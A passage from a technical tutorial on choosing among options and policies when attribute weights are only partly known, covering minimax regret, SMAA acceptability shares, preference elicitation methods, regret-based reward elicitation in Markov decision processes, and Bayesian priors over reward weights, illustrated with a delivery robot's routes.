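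Minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that adding an option can reverse the order of two others even when the new option isn't chosen. Salo and Hämäläinen illustrate this with two attributes and no information about the weights. One option scores (0.4, 0.6) and another (0.6, 0.3). Their maximum regrets are 0.2 and 0.3, so the rule selects the first. When a third option with scores (0.8, 0.1) is added, the maximum regrets become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, so the rule selects the second. Maximin avoids this problem because each option's lowest total depends only on its own scores.

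### Shares of the weight set

Another approach is to measure how much of the weight set favours each option. In *SMAA* (stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis), Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) worked out which weights would make each option the preferred one, instead of asking people for their weights, as is usual. An option's acceptability is the share of the weight set in which it comes first. Later versions also record how often it comes second, third and so on.

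A short calculation gives the exact share of the ranked weight set in which A beats B. The set is a tetrahedron, and A's lead over B at its four corners is 0.4, 0, −0.133 and −0.15. The lead changes linearly along each edge. On the edges from the first corner, where clearance has all the weight, the lead reaches zero at the second corner, three quarters of the way to the third (0.4/0.533) and 8/11 of the way to the fourth (0.4/0.55). A therefore wins inside a smaller tetrahedron with the same first corner, whose edges from that corner are 1, 3/4 and 8/11 of the original lengths. Its share of the volume is the product of these fractions, 6/11, or about 55 per cent.

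Without the ranking, the corners are the four vectors that put all the weight on one attribute, and A's lead over B at these corners is 0.4, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.2. Along the edges from the first corner to the other three, the lead reaches zero at 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3 of the way, so A beats B on 1/6 of the set. C is the best route wherever energy has more than half the weight, which is another 1/8 of the set, and B is best on the remaining 17/24. The ranking therefore raises A's share from 17 to 55 per cent and lowers B's from 71 to 45 per cent.

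The calculation is this simple because A is ahead at only one corner. In general, analysts estimate the shares by drawing weight vectors at random. Tervonen's thesis on SMAA describes the procedure.

1. Draw a weight vector by cutting the line from 0 to 1 at random points, as in the simulations of surrogate weights. Cuts at 0.15, 0.62 and 0.90 give weights of 0.15, 0.47, 0.28 and 0.10.
2. If the person has ranked the attributes, sort the weights to match: 0.47, 0.28, 0.15 and 0.10.
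3. Score every option with these weights and record its rank. Here B beats A by 0.618 to 0.614.
4. Repeat, and divide each count by the number of draws.

To estimate a share to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, the analyst needs at most 1.96²/(4 × 0.01²) = 9,604 draws, however many attributes there are. If attributes have minimum weights, the analyst assigns those first, as for ROC, but then divides the remainder at random. If they have maximum weights, the analyst discards any draw in which a weight exceeds its maximum.

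This becomes wasteful when the constraints leave only a small part of the original set. Tervonen, van Valkenhoef and colleagues (2013), in *Hit-And-Run enables efficient weight generation for simulation-based multiple criteria decision analysis*, use a method that stays inside the weight set. From a point in the set, it picks a random direction, finds where that line meets the boundary on either side, and moves to a random point in between. Successive points are close together, so to get evenly spread samples for n attributes the analyst keeps only one point in every (n − 1)³, which is one in 27 for four attributes and one in 729 for ten.

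The draws also show what preferences would typically lead someone to choose each option. Averaging the weights for which an option wins gives its central weights. On the ranked weight set, these are about (0.61, 0.23, 0.11, 0.05) for A and (0.41, 0.32, 0.19, 0.08) for B. An operator who can't specify weights unaided may be able to say which of these two profiles better matches their priorities.

Tervonen applied SMAA to ten designs for a group of elevators in a 20-storey office building. The criteria were cost, floor area and four measures of waiting and travel time, whose values came from traffic simulations. When scores are uncertain, as these were, SMAA also computes a confidence factor for each option, which is the probability that the option is the best when the weights are its central weights. Tervonen eliminated half the designs because their confidence factors were low, used the acceptabilities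 to identify four good ones, and recommended one of the four as a compromise.

The study also showed a problem with random weights. The four time measures were so strongly correlated that they effectively measured one criterion, passenger service, which would have received two thirds of the weight on average if all six weights had been drawn at random. Tervonen limited this effect by giving cost and floor area at least 10 per cent of the weight each. In the robot example, smoothness would gain weight in the same way if the designer split it into jolts, swerves and sudden stops. Sampling evenly over the weights is therefore a judgment about how much each attribute matters, and that judgment changes with the list of attributes.

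Salo and Hämäläinen show that rankings by acceptability can also reverse when the analyst adds an option. With two attributes, an option scoring (0.7, 0) beats one scoring (0, 0.6) on 7/13 of the weights. Adding a third option scoring (0.6, 0.225), which takes most of its share from the first, changes the shares to 4/13, 5/13 and 4/13. The second option now leads, much as a candidate can win an election because two similar rivals split the vote. Comparing the options in pairs avoids this, since the third option does not affect the original 7/13.

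One way to soften the split is to also accept options that come close to winning. *Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* includes these options in its analysis and calls them quasi-optimal. With a tolerance of 0.05, A is quasi-optimal on 76 per cent of the ranked weight set and B on 63 per cent.

### A different unit reverses every rule

The rules so far compare values across weight vectors, so their choices can depend on how the analyst normalises the weights. If the weights sum to one, a unit of value is the gain from moving every attribute from its worst level to its best. But the analyst could just as well give clearance a weight of 1, as in direct rating, and let the other weights lie anywhere below it in the stated order. A unit is then the gain from moving clearance alone from its worst level to its best.

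| Rule | A and B, weights sum to one | Choice | A and B, clearance has weight 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum total (maximin) | 0.45, 0.60 | B | 1.00, 0.60 | A |
| Highest maximum total (maximax) | 1.00, 0.65 | A | 1.80, 2.40 | B |
| Highest midpoint of the two (central value) | 0.725, 0.625 | A | 1.40, 1.50 | B |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.15, 0.40 | A | 0.60, 0.40 | B |
| Largest share of the weight set | 6/11, 5/11 | A | 1/5, 4/5 | B |

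All five rules change their choice. The shares in the last row change because ratings that are spread evenly do not give evenly spread weights once they are scaled to sum to one. ROC and rank-sum disagree about these routes for the same reason. Punkka gives conditions under which an analyst can always find a normalisation that makes maximin, maximax or minimax regret favour either of two non-dominated options.

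One response is to let the operator choose a unit they understand, such as a second of travel time. This makes the regrets easier to judge but may make them unbounded. The ranking sets no upper limit on how many seconds a metre of clearance could be worth, so B's maximum regret in seconds is infinite until the operator gives one.

Punkka's alternative is to report only results that don't depend on the unit. These include dominance and the ranking interval, which is the best and worst rank an option can take over the weight set. On the ranked weight set, A can come anywhere from first to fourth, B first or second, C second or third, and D third or fourth. These intervals are the same under both normalisations. A is the riskier choice in terms of rank, but the intervals don't measure how much value separates the ranks.

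Simulations give some evidence on which rules work best, under the usual assumption that the true weights are evenly spread. Jimenez-Martín, Mateos and Sabio, in *Dominance Measuring Methods within MAVT/MAUT with Imprecise Information concerning Decision-Makers’ Preferences*, review methods that score each option from the range of its lead over each rival. A's lead over B runs from −0.15 to 0.40, for example, and 73 per cent of that range is above zero. One method uses this proportion to measure how strongly A beats B, then adds up the proportions over all of A's rivals. Its hit rate is about the same as ROC's when people rank the weights. When they give intervals instead, it does slightly worse than SMAA but better than maximin and minimax regret.

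Salo and Hämäläinen suspect that some simulations with intervals favour rules that use the middle of the weight set. These simulations create each interval by multiplying and dividing the true ratio between two weights by the same factor. This always puts the true ratio at the centre of the interval (on a logarithmic scale), which gives such rules an advantage they would not have with real people.

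### Asking only until one option remains

No rule settles the choice without an assumption from the analyst, but the analyst can instead ask the operator for more information. Such methods are called preference programming. The analyst collects a few answers, checks which options remain, and stops if one option dominates the rest or has an acceptably small maximum regret. Otherwise they ask another question, preferably about the attributes that separate the remaining options.

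Salo and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Preference Ratios in Multiattribute Evaluation (PRIME)*, developed a method that lets people answer with a range. The operator might say that the full swing in speed is worth between 50 and 80 per cent of the full swing in clearance. PRIME turns such answers into linear constraints, applies dominance and decision rules, and organises the questions into a series of tasks. In later work, Salo and Hämäläinen suggest starting with ranges so wide that the person is almost certain of them. This may already eliminate many options, and the ranges are then narrowed only for those that remain. At first, they would remove options only by dominance, because a less strict rule might discard an option that the narrower ranges would have favoured.

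FITradeoff, which de Almeida and colleagues introduced in 2016, asks for simple preferences instead of ranges. After the operator has ranked the swings, the analyst describes two imaginary routes, each at the worst level on all but one attribute. One has 1.5 metres of clearance, halfway between worst and best, and the other takes 40 seconds, the best time. Their values are ½w₁ and w₂, so preferring the fast route implies that w₂ ≥ ½w₁. After each answer, linear programs determine which options are still potentially optimal.

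Three answers of this kind could settle the choice for the robot. Suppose the operator prefers the fast route, then prefers the best energy use to a halfway travel time (w₃ ≥ ½w₂), and still prefers the fast route when the other route offers 2 metres of clearance (w₂ ≥ ¾w₁). Speed and energy together then have at least 1⅛ times the weight of clearance. A can be the choice only if clearance outweighs the two combined, so B is the only option left. If the operator had given the opposite answers to the first two questions, speed would have at most half the weight of clearance, and energy and smoothness at most a quarter each, so A would have been chosen after two answers.

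The simulation study of FITradeoff measured how many questions the method needs. The traditional trade-off procedure fixes all n weights with n − 1 answers, but for each answer the person must identify a point at which they find two options exactly equal. If they also answer two easier questions to narrow down each point, the total is 3(n − 1) questions. The table gives the percentage of problems that FITradeoff solved within each of these limits, for nearly equal weights (the largest 1.5 times the smallest) and less equal weights (4 times the smallest).

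| Attributes | n − 1 questions | Nearly equal | Less equal | 3(n − 1) questions | Nearly equal | Less equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 35 | 6 | 92 | 75 |
| 5 | 4 | 63 | 31 | 12 | 88 | 75 |
| 10 | 9 | 58 | 16 | 27 | 79 | 67 |
| 15 | 14 | 52 | 10 | 42 | 71 | 49 |

With weights ten times apart, the results were close to those in the "less equal" columns, except for problems with three attributes. Going from 30 to 70 options lowered the percentage solved within either limit by only 1 to 5 points, because most of the extra options never come into contention.

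The study presents these figures as confirmation that FITradeoff needs fewer questions. This is true for most problems with up to ten attributes, if 3(n − 1) is the right comparison. But after 3(n − 1) questions the traditional procedure would have solved every problem, while FITradeoff still had a quarter of the five-attribute problems with less equal weights to solve, and half of the fifteen-attribute ones. FITradeoff's clearer advantage is that people only have to say which of two things they prefer. Choosing questions better may also reduce the number needed. A Python package on PyPI offers variants of FITradeoff that sample the remaining weight vectors and pick the question expected to be most informative.

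The analyst should stop asking questions when another one would take more effort than it is likely to be worth. Salo and Hämäläinen formalise this by adding a measure of the effort to the expected loss from a wrong choice and minimising the sum. If precise answers take enough effort, the sum is lowest when the weights are not fully specified. They don't expect anyone to carry out the full calculation, because specifying the probabilities would take more effort than it saves.

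When only two routes remain, the analyst can skip the weights and ask the operator to choose between them. This takes only one question, but it is harder than FITradeoff's because all four attributes differ at once. The analyst can make it slightly easier by asking whether the operator would rather raise clearance from worst to best, or raise speed and energy from worst to best and smoothness halfway. The first improvement has value w₁ and the second w₂ + w₃ + ½w₄, so the answer decides between A and B. It also remains useful the next time the robot faces a similar pair of routes.

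## The same checks when the options are policies

So far the robot has chosen once, from four fixed routes. A robot that replans on the way makes a new choice at every junction, and chance affects what follows, since a door may be shut or a trolley may block the way. Researchers model such problems as Markov decision processes, which have a set of states (where the robot is and what is around it), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value is the average total reward from following it, with each step's reward weighted γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a discount factor such as 0.95.

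### A policy's value is a weighted sum

If the reward at each step is w·φ, the weights are the same at every step and factor out of the total:

V(π) = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …].

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's expected feature totals. Suppose the corridor on route A is shut a quarter of the time, and the robot then takes route B. This policy's expected scores are three quarters of A's plus one quarter of B's, or (0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.35). The policy is one more row in the table of routes, so the dominance and regret tests apply as before. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy (2016), in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, compare policies this way, minimising w·(μ(π) − μ(π′)) over the weight set. The operator now has to rank swings in the totals, because a feature that varies a lot at a single step may vary little over a whole trip.

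The difficulty is the number of rows. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, policies that always take the same action in the same state. With 128 states and 5 actions there are more than 10⁸⁹.

Fortunately, the designer doesn't have to list them. Let f(s,a) be the average number of times, after discounting, that a policy takes action a in state s. Non-negative numbers f(s,a) describe a real policy exactly when departures from every state balance arrivals:

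Σₐ f(s,a) = α(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) f(s′,a′),

where α(s) is the probability of starting in s and the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. These constraints are linear, and so are the feature totals, so one linear program can search all the policies at once. To find out whether any policy dominates a given one under the operator's ranking, the designer looks for frequencies whose running feature totals are never below that policy's, and maximises the sum of the leads. If the maximum is zero, nothing dominates it.

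In a one-off choice, an option can be undominated without being the best for any weights. Route Z, with scores of (0.4, 0.4), was such an option next to X (1, 0) and Y (0, 1). The search over policies avoids this complication because it includes policies that choose at random. A coin toss between X and Y scores (0.5, 0.5) on average, which dominates Z. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives the general result for non-negative weights. If the transition probabilities are known, every undominated policy is optimal for some vector of strictly positive weights.

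### Minimax regret over unknown rewards

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start from less structure. They give every combination of state and action its own unknown reward, which is like giving each combination its own feature and weight. Whatever the user has said confines the reward vector r to a polytope, a bounded set with flat sides. They then look for the policy f with the smallest maximum regret:

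min over f of the max over r and g of (r·g − r·f),

where r is any reward in the polytope and g is any rival policy.

Planning algorithms usually work backwards one step at a time. Computing regret this way would let the worst-case reward for the same corridor change from one step to the next, although the user has only one reward function. Regan and Boutilier therefore solve the whole problem at once by constraint generation, which alternates between two optimisations.

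1. The master problem keeps a list of rewards, each with its best policy, and finds the policy f whose largest loss over that list is smallest. This is a linear program.
2. The subproblem searches the whole polytope for the reward and rival policy against which f loses most.
3. If this loss is no larger than the master problem's, f is the answer. Otherwise the new pair joins the list and the master problem runs again.

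For the four delivery routes and the operator's ranking, suppose the master problem starts with A. The subproblem finds that A loses most when all the weights are equal, where B is ahead by 0.15. With that pair on the list, the master problem switches to B, and the subproblem finds that B loses 0.4 to A if clearance has all the weight. The master problem then chooses A with probability 8/11 and B with probability 3/11. The expected loss is now 0.109 in both cases, the subproblem finds nothing worse, and the procedure stops. Choosing at random lowers the maximum regret from 0.15 to 0.109, but that figure is an average over many trips. On any single trip, the robot takes either A or B and incurs that route's full regret.

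The master problem can be solved quickly, but the subproblem is slow because it multiplies two unknowns, r and g. Regan and Boutilier turn the subproblem into a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each state and action, and find the exact calculation feasible only for small problems. Letting these variables take fractional values makes it much faster. The error in minimax regret was well under 10 per cent on average, but the result is only a lower bound.

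This difficulty largely disappears if the operator has ranked a few features. For a fixed policy, regret is a convex function of the weights, so it is largest at a corner of the weight set. Regan and Boutilier use the same fact but can't list the corners, because separate bounds on 50 rewards produce 2⁵⁰ of them. The ranked weight set for n features has only n corners. The designer can find the exact minimax-regret policy by solving n ordinary planning problems, one for each corner, and then a master problem with n constraints. For the robot, that means four planning problems, however many junctions the building has. Partial rankings and extra bounds can add corners, but with few features the number usually stays manageable.

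### Asking only about rewards that matter

If the maximum regret is too large, Regan and Boutilier ask the user a bound query, which is whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least b. They set b at the midpoint of the current interval, so either answer halves it. An analyst can rephrase the query as a choice between the outcome itself and a gamble between a better and a worse one, so the user doesn't have to think in numbers.

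To choose which reward to ask about, they multiply the length of each reward's interval by how often the current policy or its worst-case rival takes that action in that state, and pick the one with the largest product. A wide interval is harmless if neither policy ever collects the reward. For comparison, they tried always halving the widest interval.

They tested both rules on 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, which gave 50 unknown rewards per problem. With the first rule, maximum regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 queries on average, or fewer than two per reward. A near-optimal policy appeared before the fiftieth query, and the remaining queries mostly served to prove that it was good. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8 per cent of their original total length. The second rule, which halves the widest interval each time, left only 15.6 per cent but reduced regret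 more slowly.

The second test was a computing system that divides three units of resource between two servers as demand changes. It had 90 states and 10 actions, so there were 900 rewards. Each answer took a lot of computation, because a server has to run an optimisation and simulation to calculate the value of an allocation to that server. Regret was almost zero after 200 queries, which covered 106.5 different rewards on average, about 12 per cent of the total. Queries chosen with the maximin policy covered just over 68 per cent of the rewards and reduced regret more slowly.

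In these tests the answers came from the true reward function, so they were always correct. Real people may confuse the reward for a state with the value of what it leads to, as Regan and Boutilier acknowledge. An operator might rate the lobby highly because the lifts are there, and the robot would then earn a reward for standing in the lobby. Comparing whole trips, or summaries of what happens on them, avoids this confusion but takes more effort.

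Because so much uncertainty remains, the answers may not carry over to another setting. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a regret bound for one set of policies generally doesn't hold for another, while a good estimate of the weights does. If the hospital opens a new wing, rewards nobody asked about may start to matter. The paper also shows what it would take to learn the weights through regret. Suppose that for every direction the weight vector could have, there is an option whose scores form the unit vector in that direction. If the true weights are w and the robot acts on ŵ, both of length one, its regret is 1 − w·ŵ, which equals half the squared distance between them. A maximum regret of ε²/2 therefore guarantees that ŵ is within ε of w. A real building offers far fewer options, so a small regret there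 guarantees much less about the weights.

### Listing the policies that could be best

A second approach to the slow subproblem is to list the possible rivals in advance. The worst-case rival is always the best policy for some possible reward. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call such policies nondominated. In a one-off choice, this property would be called potential optimality rather than nondominance, but the two almost coincide once policies can choose at random. With the full list, a small linear program for each rival replaces the mixed-integer program, which cut the calculation time to roughly a tenth.

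The algorithm starts the list with the best policy for an arbitrary reward. It then changes that policy's action in one state and uses a linear program to search for a reward at which the altered policy beats every policy on the list. If it finds one, it adds the best policy for that reward. The list is provably complete when no one-state change to any policy on it yields such a reward.

The length of the list depends mostly on the number of unknown reward parameters. For a reward based on two yes-or-no attributes, the list grew from 3.5 policies to 11.3 on average when the number of states rose from 4 to 64. The table shows how the length changed with more attributes when the number of states stayed at 64. Each attribute adds two parameters.

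| Reward parameters | Nondominated policies (mean) | Mean time to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The numbers also varied greatly from problem to problem, with standard deviations close to the means in the last three rows.

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, build the same list of nondominated policies faster. Each policy is the best in one region of the reward polytope, and neighbouring regions share borders. Their algorithm computes the borders of one region, crosses each border to find the neighbouring policy, and continues until it has visited every region. The time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, so the method was often orders of magnitude faster than Regan and Boutilier's, but it can't shorten the list.

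A partial list of policies is often enough. With 256 states and six reward parameters, 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2 per cent. Finding them took under two hours, but a designer can do this before the interview starts. Each regret calculation then took less than 0.4 seconds. If the best policy on the partial list is never more than ε worse than the true best, the calculated minimax regret is at most ε too low. Regan and Boutilier also prove that the chosen policy's maximum regret is within 2ε of the smallest possible. The bound tightens to ε if the robot can still choose any policy, because leaving policies off the list lowers each policy's calculated maximum regret by between 0 and ε.

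Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, adjust the list of policies during the interview. Each answer shrinks the reward polytope, and the algorithm removes listed policies that are no longer the best anywhere in it, which makes room for new ones. To choose new policies, it divides the polytope into regions according to which listed policy is best. Within a region, the gap between that policy and the true best is a convex function of the reward, so it is largest at a corner. The algorithm finds the corner with the largest gap and adds the policy that is best there. That gap also gives the error bound ε.

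They tested this on a simulated system that helps people with dementia wash their hands or complete similar tasks. At each of 14 steps, the system can wait, give a more or less intrusive prompt, or call a caregiver. Twelve unknown parameters describe how the caregiver values finishing the task, making progress, avoiding delay and avoiding prompts. Both versions of the method kept less than 5 per cent of the nondominated policies, so that they could calculate regret within a second. With a fixed list, the bound on regret stopped falling after about 40 queries, at 18 per cent of its initial level. With updates to the list during a ten-second pause after each query, the method found the optimal policy after about 60 queries. It reduced regret to 20 per cent of the initial level after about 12 queries, compared with almost 35 for the fixed list.

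These examples are tractable partly because their rewards have few parameters. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) develop questions and algorithms for rewards that are sums over separate attributes, as in the additive value model. Three attributes with four levels each have 64 combinations, but an additive reward over them needs at most 12 numbers.

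Listing the policies first can also reduce the number of questions a person must answer. In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (2013), Weng and Zanuttini assume that people can only put the unknown rewards in order, and the user makes further comparisons while their algorithm plans. Alizadeh and colleagues instead find an approximate set of nondominated policies first, then ask the person to choose between pairs of them. They pick pairs for which about half of the weights drawn at random from the weight set favor each policy. With 128 states and three weights, their method needed about 16 questions to reach a similar error to interactive value iteration, which needed 42. However, it took about four hours of computing time in total for 50 simulated users, compared with six minutes for interactive value iteration.

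### Why a ranking goes so far in Tetris

Tetris shows another way to avoid comparing a huge number of policies. Players fit falling pieces into a grid, and each full row disappears. Most programs for the game score every possible placement with a weighted sum of features and choose the highest. The features describe the placement and the position it leaves, so they serve as a proxy for everything that happens later. Each decision is then a one-off choice again, between a few placements.

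Algorta and Şimşek (2019), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, describe a rule that Pierre Dellacherie tuned by hand. It gives a weight of −4 to holes (empty squares with a full one above), −1 to the piece's landing height and to three other features, and +1 to a measure of how much of the piece disappears in completed rows. It cleared an average of 660,000 rows per game.

Suppose one placement leaves one fewer hole than another but lands one row higher. The signs of the weights don't settle which is better, but the first is better if holes matter more than height, because the running totals of the differences are 1 and 0, and neither is negative. If the first placement lands three rows higher, the totals are 1 and −2, and knowing the order of the weights is no longer enough to decide. Dellacherie's weights still favour the first placement, because one fewer hole counts for 4 and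 three extra rows count against it for 3.

Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal (2016), in *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris*, examined how often such tests settle the choice during play. The median number of possible placements is 17. Algorta and Şimşek report that a median of 3 remain after removing every placement that another beats based only on the signs of the weights. Using the order of the weights as well reduces the median to 1, so in at least half the positions the move can be chosen without knowing the exact weights. The 2016 study also found many cases of noncompensation, in which the most important feature that differs between two placements decides the comparison, whatever the less important ones favour.

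This result is much better than in the simulations of one-off choices, where a ranking seldom left a single option. Those simulations drew the scores independently, whereas a clumsy Tetris placement probably does badly on several features at once. Simple dominance also occurs in backgammon, but the results from these games may not carry over to a robot whose safest routes are its slowest. The Tetris weights also measure how well each feature predicts a good score, not how much a player values it. The eliminations are therefore correct only if the signs and order of the weights are right and a weighted sum of these features predicts well how the rest of the game will go.

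### Many objectives and the remaining limits

Recent work on multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act under several separate rewards, uses much the same list of policies. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses the term "convex coverage set" for a minimal list that contains an optimal policy for every weight vector. Many researchers train a single neural network that takes the weights as input, rather than storing such a list. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the usual training method, which draws a new weight vector for each episode and rewards the network according to it. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) aims to cover all the undominated trade-offs with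 one such network.

These methods usually draw weights from the whole simplex. A designer who has the operator's ranking could sort the weights in each draw into that order, which for four features concentrates training on 1/24 of the simplex. The designer could then use the network to generate rival policies for a regret calculation. But if the network performs badly for some weights, the calculation will underestimate the regret, as with an incomplete list, and the designer won't have a bound on the error.

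Collecting data for many weight vectors is less of a problem than listing policies. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) gives a method that handles every choice of weights with one dataset gathered from a simulator. Even by a direct argument, the amount of data needed grows only linearly with the number of objectives, while Regan and Boutilier's list grew from 2 policies to 6,116 as the number of parameters went from two to eight. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this growth by compressing the rewards into fewer dimensions. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) looks for a small portfolio of language model policies. Its method finds which weight vectors each candidate serves well enough, then repeatedly adds the candidate that covers the most remaining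 vectors.

Other work restricts the weights to a region. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), a study of healthcare operations, has language models generate weights, puts bounds around the results and optimises for the worst case within those bounds. This guards against variation in the models' answers, but not against a bias they all share. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves that policies optimal for a learned reward are Pareto-optimal for the true one if the weights are within a certain distance of equal weights. An importance ranking alone does not guarantee this, because it also allows one feature to have all the weight.

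A designer may also read a ranking as a strict priority, so that the robot considers speed only among the policies with the best clearance. This assumption is much stronger than w₁ ≥ w₂, and it selects A from the four routes. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) compares a method based on strict priorities with a weighted sum. The best fixed weight depended on the step size, which controls how strongly the method adjusts the robot's actions at each step. A weight of 1 worked best with a step size of 8, but its success rate fell to 55.6 per cent with a step size of 32. The priority method kept one setting throughout and did at least as well as the best fixed weight at every step size. The study claims no significant advantage in average success, only that the method is less sensitive to its settings and more repeatable. That is useful if the operator means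 a strict priority and so would not accept even slightly less clearance for a much faster trip.

The hardest computational problems arise when the designer is also unsure how the world responds to the robot's actions. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) considers a finite list of possible decision processes, which may differ in their transition probabilities as well as their rewards. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for general polytopes of uncertainty, finding the single policy with the smallest maximum regret is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial conditions holds for all real numbers. Even with known transitions, the problem is NP-hard when many rewards have separate bounds, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. A designer with a trusted simulator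 and a ranking of a few features avoids both difficulties, because the number of planning problems equals the number of features. The designer must still solve each planning problem, which for a robot with cameras and continuous movement usually means training a network and accepting an approximate answer.

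## Putting importance answers into a Bayesian posterior over reward functions

Dominance and regret methods classify each weight vector as possible or impossible, so one mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true weights. A Bayesian model instead gives each weight vector a probability. Each new answer or choice shifts the probabilities by an amount that depends on how reliable the designer considers it.

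### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The designer starts with a prior, p(w), which is a probability distribution over the weights before the robot has observed anything. The likelihood, p(data | w), is the probability that a person with weights w would have acted as this person did. Their product, rescaled to sum to one, is the posterior:

p(w | data) ∝ p(w) × p(data | w).

Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) explain in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that inverse reinforcement learning needs a prior, or something like it, because infinitely many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The designer therefore has to state which of these functions are more plausible.

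For choices, the usual likelihood extends Boltzmann noise to any number of options:

p(a | w) = exp(βw·φ(a)) / Σ exp(βw·φ(b)),

where the sum runs over every option b the person could have chosen. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths the robot could have taken, so the same formula applies, although the sum is then usually too large to compute exactly.

A cruder likelihood is enough to show how the update works. Suppose all the weights in the ranked weight set are equally likely, so A is better than B with probability 6/11. The operator then picks B, and the designer assumes that people pick the worse of two routes 10 per cent of the time. The new probability that A is better is

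(6/11 × 0.1) / (6/11 × 0.1 + 5/11 × 0.9) = 0.12.

A fixed error rate does not depend on how close the two routes are. Under Boltzmann noise with β = 10, a person picks the better route 73 per cent of the time when it leads by 0.1. B never leads A by more than 0.15 on the ranked weight set, and even at that lead this person would choose wrongly 18 per cent of the time. The choice of B is therefore weaker evidence than under a fixed error rate, and the probability that A is better falls only to 0.36.

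The prior matters at least as much. If it is spread evenly over the operator's ratings instead of over the weights, A starts with a probability of 1/5, and the same choice with a 10 per cent error rate lowers it to 0.03.

To act, the robot must turn the posterior into a single decision. As with ROC weights, a route's expected value is its value at the mean of the distribution, here the posterior mean. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report an objection from Choi and Kim, who showed that the posterior mean can imply behaviour that contradicts what the expert did. For example, suppose the designer knows only that the weights are non-negative, and the operator picks A over B. With a 10 per cent error rate, A is now better with probability 0.64, but the posterior mean favours B by 0.007. This is because B's average lead when B is better is twice A's average lead when A is better.

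This is a failure of the posterior mean if the designer wants a reward function that explains the operator's choice. But if the robot should maximise expected value, B is the right answer, given the assumed error rate. Choi and Kim recommend the most probable reward function, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. They also showed that most non-Bayesian methods for inverse reinforcement learning amount to finding this estimate under different priors and likelihoods. But the MAP estimate can also mislead when data are scarce. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the most probable weight vector before any choices are observed is zero for every feature, whatever signs and ranking the operator has given.

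### What each prior claims about the person

The direct way to use an importance answer is to restrict the prior to the weights consistent with it. The designer must still choose a distribution over those weights, and any choice adds assumptions that the operator did not state.

**Signs.** If the operator has given every sign sᵢ (+1 or −1), the designer can take a Gaussian and set it to zero wherever a sign is wrong:

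p(w) ∝ exp(−(w₁² + … + wₙ²)/2τ²) if every sᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

This treats the signs as certain and the sizes as unrelated to one another. Where only the direction of w matters, a uniform distribution on the matching part of the sphere is equivalent, because the Gaussian favours no direction over any other. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses such a sphere for the opposite problem, in which a person infers a robot's weights. The person's belief starts as the whole sphere, or as part of it if they already know, for example, that every extra step lowers the robot's reward. Each demonstration then removes another part. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, the person infers that mud lowers its reward at least as much as two steps do. This inference assumes that the demonstrator makes no mistakes,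 which is reasonable for a robot that plans optimally but not for a person.

**Few large weights.** A Laplace prior, p(w) ∝ exp(−(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)/b), puts more probability than a Gaussian on both very small and very large weights. If the signs are known and the designer divides the weights by their total, they are uniformly distributed over the simplex, which is the distribution used to derive the ROC weights. A Gaussian gives more equal weights. With two ranked attributes, the larger weight averages 72 per cent of the total, between the ROC and ROD figures.

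A Laplace prior is only a weak assumption of sparsity, though designers often describe it as a sparsity assumption. With 20 features, the three largest weights make up on average only 41 per cent of the total. The prior also gives no probability to a weight of exactly zero, although the MAP estimate often contains zeros.

**Only a few matter.** A spike-and-slab prior comes closer to what people mean by this answer. Each weight is exactly zero with probability 1 − π (the spike), and is otherwise drawn from a wide Gaussian (the slab). With 20 features and π = 0.15, three features matter on average, and the number is usually between one and five. If the operator says that exactly three matter, the designer can give equal probability to each of the 1,140 sets of three.

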